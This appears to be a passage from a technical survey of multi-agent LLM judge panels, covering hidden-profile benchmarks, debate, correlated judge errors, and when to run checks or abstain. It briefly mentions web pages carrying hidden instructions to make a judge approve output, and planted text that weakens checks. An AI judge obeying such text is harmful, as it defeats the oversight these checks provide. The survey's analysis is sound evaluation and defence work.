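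Discussion may not help. Stasser and Titus argued that group members tend to discuss what they already have in common and whatever supports the choice they already prefer. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, observed the first tendency in three-person groups trying to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

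### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models. In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate during a flood. They all know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one fact that the others lack:

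- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. As with the timer, no single fact is enough. The agents don't know which of their facts the others lack. They vote, discuss the problem in short messages and vote again.

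Li and colleagues first gave three tasks to groups of GPT-4.1 agents and to 96 people in groups of four. The scores are the average share of group members who chose the right option.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

Before discussion, both people and GPT-4.1 did worse than random guessing among the three options, because the shared facts point to a wrong option. When given every fact, GPT-4.1 solved these tasks more often than people did, so its difficulty lay in the discussion. Discussion closed about half of the gap between accuracy before discussion and accuracy with every fact for people, and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1.

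On the full benchmark, groups of agents from 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The gap ranged from 31 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 75 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Neither a model's size nor its score with all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups did. Newer models have since replaced these, so the gap may have changed.

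The tasks are also deliberately difficult for groups. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% when given every fact and at most 20% without discussion. The benchmark shows what happens when evidence is split this way, but not how often a panel of judges would face such a split.

### Why the discussions failed

A group can fail because nobody mentions the deciding facts or because nobody puts them together. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

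| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the agents had disclosed all the facts, they nearly always combined them correctly. The main failure was in disclosure, because agents often agreed on the option that the shared facts favoured before anyone had mentioned the unshared ones.

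In the exchange procedure, each agent states one or two relevant facts per round and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain. This worked well even though nobody told the agents that their facts differed. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% with ordinary discussion on the full benchmark, more than three times its score on this mostly random sample of tasks. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

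Asking agents to be open was less effective. On the three original tasks, an instruction to share all information raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 46.7%, and a warning that others might have different facts raised it to 36.7%. Adding an agent that argued against the others raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

In a panel of tool-using judges, the software that runs the tools already has every observation and can share them all, much as in the last row of the table. The panel then doesn't have to rely on what its members choose to mention.

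### Consilience

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tried to improve the discussion itself by adding a controller that decides what should happen next. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each possible answer. The system uses these reports and the transcript to calculate a score for the state of the discussion, where lower is better:

J = α_H·H + α_D·D + α_R·R − α_G·G + α_C·C + α_P·P

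H is the group's uncertainty and D is the disagreement between agents. R measures how repetitive the last message was, and G measures how much new evidence it added. C is the length of the transcript, and P is a penalty for becoming confident early on weak evidence. The researchers set the weights in advance.

The controller then proposes one of four actions. It can ask the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or it can ask the agent that has spoken least to supply a new fact or contribute evidence. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.

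Before carrying out a proposal, the system tries every available action from the same point and compares the resulting scores. If the proposed challenge would bring J to 0.50 and a request for new evidence would bring it to 0.42, the proposal has a regret of 0.08. The system accepts a proposal whose regret is below a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the lowest regret. The threshold is based on regrets from earlier discussions. With 19 earlier discussions and a permitted error rate of 10%, it is the 18th smallest regret. If the new discussion resembles the earlier ones, the proposal's regret in a given round will be within the threshold at least 90% of the time.

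This guarantee applies only to J. Babu and colleagues acknowledge that an action with low regret doesn't necessarily make the group more likely to be right. The threshold also doesn't save any computation, because the system has to try every action to calculate the regret.

Across 15 models on HiddenBench, a controller with fixed rules and no acceptance threshold averaged 84.3% accuracy, compared with 28.5% when agents spoke in a fixed order. On the 12 models tested both ways, the controller averaged about 83% with the threshold and 82% without it, so the threshold seems to have contributed little. Part of the gain seems to have come from two of the controller's actions. Removing the action that brings in quiet agents lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average, and removing the request for new facts lowered it by 3.8, but removing the request to explain disagreements didn't change it.

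Agents that had every fact from the start averaged 73.1%, less than the controlled groups. But those agents voted without discussion, so they had fewer chances to work through the evidence. Consilience's prompts also separately list the facts that only the agent can see, which HiddenBench's own prompts don't do. If the groups that spoke in a fixed order didn't get this list, some of the improvement may come from the list rather than the controller. Such lists are easy to supply in a panel of judges, since the software can track which judge made each tool call.

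On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, the best controller raised accuracy from 49.8% to 66.8%, a smaller gain than on the first set. Here too, groups that talked did better than agents that had all the information but didn't talk.

### More debate over the same evidence

In both benchmarks, agents can learn facts they lack through discussion. Many panels of AI judges have no such facts to share, because every member has read the same packet.

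Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied such a panel. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. They gave separate verdicts in the first round, then read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts in the second. A fixed rule, mainly a majority vote, produced the final answer.

Compared with a single GPT-5 mini judge, the panel's accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on one of six datasets and 4.4 points lower on another. It was reliably better on two datasets, reliably worse on one and not clearly different on three. These differences don't isolate the effect of debate, because the panel and the single judge ran on different models. When Ji used another model for the single judge, the panel's largest gain became a small loss.

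The panel's second-round arguments usually meant nearly the same thing as what the agents had written in the first round. The advocate and the domain expert also made largely the same mistakes, with error correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 depending on the dataset. Ji then rewrote the role instructions in seven ways and tested them on 120 items. The best version corrected seven answers, all on items where the original panel had abstained. On 49 items, the panel was wrong with the original instructions and with every rewrite.

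Ji concludes that the debate mostly changed how readily the panel accepted a claim, without adding new grounds for a decision. Reading the arguments still helped on one dataset, where agents that could see the earlier discussion were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for agents that couldn't. A judge can notice an overlooked detail by reading another judge's argument, even if both had the same text.

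### Extra roles in a controlled comparison

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) made a cleaner comparison, with the same model and nearly the same amount of computation. For each of 300 claims, every procedure received the same packet of evidence collected by human fact-checkers, mixed with passages about other claims. No procedure could search for more.

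The Tribunal is a procedure in which an advocate and a challenger each propose findings and quote the passages that support them. Ordinary code checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to prove, and the code admits a finding only if the auditor interprets the quotation the same way as the role that proposed the finding. A fixed rule turns the admitted findings into a verdict, or into an abstention if there are none.

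The results below are for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, in every role:

| Procedure | Correct out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,800 |
| Majority of five readings by the same judge | 196 | 18,700 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,200 |
| One judge, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | 21,000 |

The Tribunal alone did worse than a single judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had gotten right. When the Tribunal was used only to overrule the judge, it corrected 16 verdicts and changed seven correct ones to wrong. Asking the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, did just as well and used slightly fewer tokens. Both gains are about three percentage points, which is close to the smallest difference that a test on 300 claims can detect.

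Despite its extra roles, the Tribunal behaved much like a second judge reading the same packet. When Pavlíček and colleagues put different models in different roles, the auditor's model largely determined the outcome. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95% of claims, whatever models proposed the findings. Tribunals with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72 to 75%.

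An auditor from another developer didn't reduce the errors that the Tribunal shared with the judge. A larger model, Qwen 3.5 27B, wasn't a better judge either. It was right on only 156 claims, mainly because it more often answered that the evidence was insufficient. The researchers had developed their instructions with the smaller model, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

These results fit an older finding about people. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked three-person groups to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers tended to combine their members' opinions and did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups with members who knew each other tended to pool information and did best when each member had clues the others lacked. Similarly, several independent readings may be as good as a debate when all the judges on a panel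 have the same evidence, but judges with different evidence need to exchange it.

### Does sharing destroy independence?

One objection to sharing evidence is that judges who read each other's findings no longer err independently. After discussion they may all make the same error, whereas a majority might have outvoted separate errors. Earlier work reviewed by Pavlíček and colleagues found that language-model agents in a discussion sometimes abandon a correct answer to join a wrong consensus, and that a judge's score drifts towards an earlier score in its context, even when the judge is told to ignore that score.

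But judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges never communicate. In the timer example, both judges approve every patch, including the faulty ones, so they make exactly the same errors and the panel has just one effective vote. Sharing the two units removes all of these errors, and the panel loses no independence because it had none.

The objection is stronger when judges share verdicts than when they share observations. "The function returns milliseconds" gives the second judge something to reason with, whereas "I approve" mainly gives it something to copy. A panel can keep most of the benefits of both independence and sharing if it proceeds in this order:

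1. Each judge examines the output alone and records a verdict.
2. The software circulates every judge's observations with their sources, but withholds the verdicts, scores and interpretations.
3. The judges decide again from the combined observations.

The developer needs separate verdicts, recorded before any discussion can influence them, to measure how often each judge errs and how much their errors overlap. Collecting facts before a discussion may also help people share them. According to *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of psychological research, people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention things that only they know.

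An early verdict can also become a commitment, since people tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already prefer. People can't easily forget their first vote, but with language models a developer can reduce this risk by starting the final step in a fresh context that contains the packet and the pooled observations but no earlier verdict.

The panel should still count a shared observation only once, however many final verdicts rest on it. Several final readings can help catch a careless one, as the five readings did in the fact-checking test, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the observation is true.

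### What to circulate

When judges share evidence instead of votes, a misleading search result can mislead all of them, not just the judge who found it. Each observation therefore needs a source that the other judges can trace and enough context to show what it is about.

In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence and left only passages about other claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the judges received a passage about an unrelated news story, in which a statement was traced to "a prank website called React 365". The advocate and the challenger both quoted it as a refutation, the auditor agreed, and the Tribunal ruled the claim false. The quotation was exact and traceable, but the judges could not tell from it which statement had come from the website.

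A real panel may collect thousands of lines of output, far more than the eight or so short facts HiddenBench gives each agent, and extra material can make a judge less accurate. But if each judge passes on only what seems important, this could remove the facts that are decisive only in combination. The judge who saw milliseconds, for example, had no reason to think that the unit mattered. One compromise is to circulate a short, neutral line for every observation, with a link to the full output, so that a judge who notices a possible connection can look up the details.

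HiddenBench comes closest to testing this order of voting and sharing. Its agents vote alone, exchange facts and vote again, but they don't use tools or have to deal with faulty observations. In a panel whose tools can return faulty observations, the first verdicts offer a partial safeguard. If most judges approved an output and then rejected it because of a single new observation, that observation is worth reproducing before the panel acts on it.

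## Deciding when a check is worth its cost

Running a test suite or searching the web takes time and money. It also exposes the judge to material that outsiders wrote, such as a web page with hidden instructions to approve the output. Most systems therefore check only some cases, and choosing which ones is called routing.

A check helps only if it can change a decision. Its value is the expected loss from mistakes without it minus the expected loss with it. Suppose a panel approves an output that has a 10% chance of being bad. A wrong approval causes a loss of 100, and a wrong rejection causes a loss of 20. The check flags 95% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones, and the developer follows its result.

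- Without the check, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10.
- With the check, it is 0.10 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.90 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.86.

The check is worth running if its fees and delay together come to no more than 9.14. If the output has a 1% chance of being bad, the check reduces the expected loss from 1 to about 0.45, so it is worth about 0.55.

If p is the chance that an approved output is bad, the value of the check is:

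V = 95p − 0.4(1 − p)

A check that costs 2 is worth running when p is above about 2.5%. When p is below about 0.4%, even a free check is useless, because more than five out of six flags would be false alarms and the developer would do better to ignore them. The check's value peaks at 15.5, when p is about 17% and approving and rejecting are equally costly. Above that point, the panel should reject by default, and the check is useful mainly for finding good outputs that would otherwise be rejected.

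Hostile content can lower a check's value as well as raise its cost. If planted text makes the check miss 50% of bad outputs instead of 5%, its value at p = 10% falls from 9.14 to 4.64.

### When the panel estimates its own risk

The weak point in this calculation is p, because the estimate usually comes from the panel. When more judges approve an output, p appears lower and a check seems less worthwhile, but the judges may all have made the same mistake.

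In the earlier example of five text-only judges with 70% accuracy, p is 1.4% if their approvals are treated as independent. A check is then worth about 1, so a developer would skip one that costs 2. If the five approvals carry only as much information as two independent votes, p is 15.5% and the same check is worth 14.4. The panel's votes on this output can't show which estimate is right.

### Measuring shared misses with JuryProbe

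In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) propose testing the panel in advance on claims known to be false. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and changed a number or a name in each. For example, they moved the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* from July 12 to July 14, 2013, and all three judges on their panel accepted the new date. The judges were small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) that saw only the claim.

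JuryProbe measures two things on the false claims:

- **Correlation of misses.** JuryProbe averages the correlation between judges' errors over all pairs, as Kohli did for nine judges, but mistakes on true claims don't count.
- **False-consensus lift.** This is the share of false claims that all the judges accepted, divided by the share expected if they had erred independently.

For three judges that accept shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of the false claims, the lift is:

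L = (share accepted by all three) / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

If each of the three judges accepts 40% of the false claims and their errors are independent, all three should accept 6.4% of those claims. If all three actually accept 19.2%, the lift is 3.

A panel counts as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance (p-value below 0.05). To test for chance, JuryProbe repeatedly shuffles which claims each judge missed while keeping the number of misses the same.

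The correlation was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. On claims that GPT-4o could identify as false, the lift was 3.1 for altered numbers and 18.1 for altered names. All three judges accepted 15.9% of these altered numbers but only 3.1% of these altered names, so a high lift doesn't mean shared misses are common. On another set of claims, a single shared miss produced a lift of 55.

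When a panel is high-risk, JuryProbe sends every claim that the majority accepted to grounded verification. The same three judges evaluate the claim again with a trusted reference text, and their new majority decides. JuryProbe keeps the original verdict for rejected claims and for all claims judged by panels that aren't high-risk.

Zhou and Lin used half of the claims to measure risk and the other half, 150 true and 150 false, to compare policies. The results are averages over ten random splits:

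| Policy | Numbers: false / true claims accepted | Numbers: claims checked | Names: false / true claims accepted | Names: claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 42.7% / 58.1% | 0 | 11.9% / 63.9% | 0 |
| Check when judges disagree | 20.1% / 76.2% | 140 | 3.5% / 84.1% | 102 |
| Check at random | 21.2% / 79.2% | 151 | 7.4% / 77.6% | 114 |
| JuryProbe | 0% / 58.1% | 151 | 0% / 63.9% | 114 |
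| Check everything | 0% / 100% | 300 | 0% / 100% | 300 |

Checking only disagreements left every unanimous error in place. On altered numbers, 42% of the panel's unanimous approvals were wrong.

JuryProbe removed all the wrong approvals but did not restore any true claims that the panel had rejected. Using the costs from the worked example and excluding the cost of checking, its mistakes cost 4.2 per claim on altered numbers, compared with 12.4 for the disagreement rule. On altered names, where unanimous errors were rare, the disagreement rule did slightly better, at 3.3 against 3.6, and needed fewer checks. On altered numbers, checking both the disagreements and the unanimous approvals would have accepted 76% of the true claims and no false ones, with about 211 checks.

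Checking every claim produced no mistakes on either set, so JuryProbe makes sense only when checks are expensive. Calls to these small judges cost about $0.00001 per claim, and the main expense is finding a trusted reference. Under Zhou and Lin's cost model, JuryProbe is the best option for altered numbers when a reference costs between 8.4 and 42.3, in the units of the worked example. Below that range it is better to check everything, and above it to check nothing. For altered names, the range is 5.8 to 15.7.

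### What the risk test adds

For a high-risk panel, JuryProbe works the same way as a simple rule that checks every approval. Its risk test saves money only when it shows that checks aren't needed. This happened in all ten splits of a set whose false claims contained an obvious contradiction, such as years in an impossible order. Skipping the checks saved about 85 references per 300 claims, but the panel accepted 1.3% of the false claims, compared with 0.9% when every approval was checked. Checking every claim, not just every approval, would have raised the share of false claims accepted to 13.8%, because the references didn't mention the added contradictions and the judges checked only for consistency with the reference.

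Zhou and Lin built that set themselves. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the test classified the panel as high-risk in every split. On commonsense claims, it did so in eight of ten splits, although the panel accepted only 2.9% of the false claims. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown when a panel judging natural claims can safely go unchecked.

Larger judges didn't solve the problem. On SciFact, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. Checking the larger panel's approvals reduced the wrong ones from 44 to 2.

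The quality of the references also matters. With simple keyword search instead of trusted references, JuryProbe still reduced the share of false SciFact claims accepted from 21.1% to 2.1%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 59.5% to 32.6%. When the judges read the correct abstract, they accepted 50.5% of true claims. The judges had to label each claim as either consistent with the reference or contradicted by it, so they may have rejected true claims because the search returned an irrelevant passage.

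A low-risk result can also go out of date. When claims with altered numbers replaced all the false claims in the set that had contained obvious contradictions, the unchecked panel accepted 42.9% of the altered claims. Repeating the risk test on new labelled claims detected this change in all ten splits. But when claims with altered names made up only 10% of the false claims, the repeated test detected the change in three of the ten splits.

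### Triggers for a check

JuryProbe decides for a whole panel and type of claim. Other systems use different triggers, and only some of these can catch a unanimous error:

| Trigger | When it starts a check | Can it catch a wrong unanimous approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The case belongs to a chosen type | Yes, within that type |
| Weak support | A judge finds its evidence too thin | Only if a judge notices the gap |
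| Low confidence | A judge is unsure of its verdict | Only if a judge is unsure |
| Disagreement | The judges' verdicts differ | No |
| JuryProbe | The panel shared too many misses in testing | Yes, for all approvals by a high-risk panel |
| Random audit | Chance selects the case | Yes, within the sample |

**Fixed rules.** Some systems described by You and colleagues choose a tool by the type of case. VerifiAgent, for example, chooses by the type of reasoning involved. The system built by Findeis and colleagues, which has a text-only fallback, also starts by identifying the type of text. A team might run tests on every patch to its payment code. Such a rule applies however confident the reviewers are, but it misses faults in code it doesn't cover.

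You et al. give OpenReward and TALE as examples of judges that rely on the text by default and search only when their evidence is weak, but the papers on these two systems describe something different.

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to decide at each step whether to call a tool or give its verdict. The model has no explicit threshold for weak evidence. Training rewards correct verdicts, with a bonus if the model also chose suitable tools. OpenReward averaged 91.3% on three sets of long factual answers, compared with 68.0% for a text-only judge trained on the same data. These tests favour a judge that can search, because a model wrote the better answer in each pair with a source document and the worse one without it. On two other benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for another text-only judge.

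*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a judge that always searches the web at least once. After each search, it assesses whether the evidence is sufficient and uses any gaps to write the next query. The published algorithm runs a fixed number of rounds, so weak evidence affects what TALE searches for, not whether it searches. When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers to one set of questions, TALE raised its agreement with people from 0.375 to 0.701 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because it always searches, TALE can catch high-confidence errors that a judge would miss if it searched only when its confidence was low.

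A cheap judge's **low confidence** can be a reason to pay for a stronger judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict. They accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, they sent on 31% and were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the fee. On two new sets, where JEV was much weaker, they sent on 74%, matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy and saved a quarter of the fee.

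GPT-6 Astra reads better than JEV, but in these tests both saw the same packet. When JEV was fully confident, they were both right or both wrong on all but two of 2,332 items. Both disagreed with the benchmark's label on about 50 items. Some of these labels may be wrong, because human reviewers found faulty labels on many items where both judges had disagreed with the benchmark. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in rubric grading, where language-model judges repeated JEV's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts on its confident errors. Escalating those cases to another reader would rarely have helped.

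Disagreement between models can trigger a further check. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges assess each case separately, and GPT-6 Astra decides any case on which they disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) applies the same trigger to solving problems. Its system accepted an answer if two models agreed on it and otherwise escalated the problem to a panel of four. It matched the full panel's accuracy on every benchmark while escalating 3% of problems in an easy maths set and 60 to 70% in the hardest sets.

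Agreement between models is stronger evidence in maths than in judging. Two models that make separate mistakes on a maths problem will often give different answers, but two judges that are both wrong will always agree if the only possible verdicts are "pass" and "fail".

**Random audit.** Checking 5% of approvals at random catches only about 5% of the wrong ones. Its main benefit is an estimate of p that doesn't come from the panel. With the check in the worked example, the share of audited approvals that it flags is f = 0.95p + 0.02(1 − p), so:

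p = (f − 0.02) / 0.93

Suppose a developer audits 300 unanimous approvals and the check flags 34 of them, or 11.3%. The estimate of p is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14%. This makes the check worth about 5 to 13 per approval, so a developer who pays 2 for it should check every unanimous approval of this kind. The audit has to sample unanimous approvals separately, because an average over all approvals could hide a high error rate among the unanimous ones.

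### Abstention when no check is available

Sometimes the evidence is unavailable, for instance because a program has no tests or a web page has disappeared. The system can still approve or reject the output, or abstain and pass the case to a person. With the costs from the worked example, the expected loss is 100p for approving and 20(1 − p) for rejecting. If a human review costs 5 and always gives the right answer, abstaining is best when p is between 5% and 75%. If the review costs 15, the range narrows to between 15% and 25%, and a review that costs more than about 16.7 is never worthwhile. If reviewers make mistakes, the expected loss from those mistakes adds to the cost of a review.

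Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, combine abstention with a confidence trigger:

1. The judge assesses an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is below a threshold t₁, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web, and the judge assesses the answer again with the results. If its uncertainty is now below t₂, the system accepts the new verdict.
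3. Otherwise the system abstains.

The developer picks a maximum error rate for accepted verdicts. The method then uses cases with known answers to find the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the upper confidence limit on the error rate below that maximum. For example, to show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a developer needs at least 29 accepted cases without an error, and more if there are any errors. With a maximum error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B could judge about 45% of the answers in one trivia test without searching.

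The guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs of thresholds on the same cases. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for this. Even that version limits only the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, so the rate could be much higher for a particular type of question.

Abstention also depends on judges reporting low confidence when they are likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues tested JEV and two GPT models on free-form answers with no reference text. The three agreed with human labels only 54 to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was 0.91 to 0.96. Most of these verdicts would have passed a confidence threshold. When a labelled sample shows that judges are close to guessing on some type of case, the system should abstain on all cases of that type.

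The available verdicts also affect how often judges abstain. When Xu gave fact-checking judges no way to report conflicting evidence, they took a side on more than 84% of the conflicting claims. When a "conflicting" verdict was available, the panel took a side on 19%.

When a judge abstains, someone still has to decide what to do with the output. Badshah and colleagues describe flagging uncertain cases for human review, but in their experiments they only leave these cases out of the automatic evaluation. In a working product, holding the output back has much the same effect as rejecting it. Releasing it, as DoorDash does with "unverified" values, has the same effect as approving it.

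If reviewers can't check every abstention, they should start with those where a review would reduce expected loss the most. With the losses used here, they should review an output with a 17% chance of being bad before one with a 50% chance, because rejecting the second without a review has an expected loss of only 10. They should also reserve some time for randomly chosen unanimous approvals, since the panel will never refer those cases.
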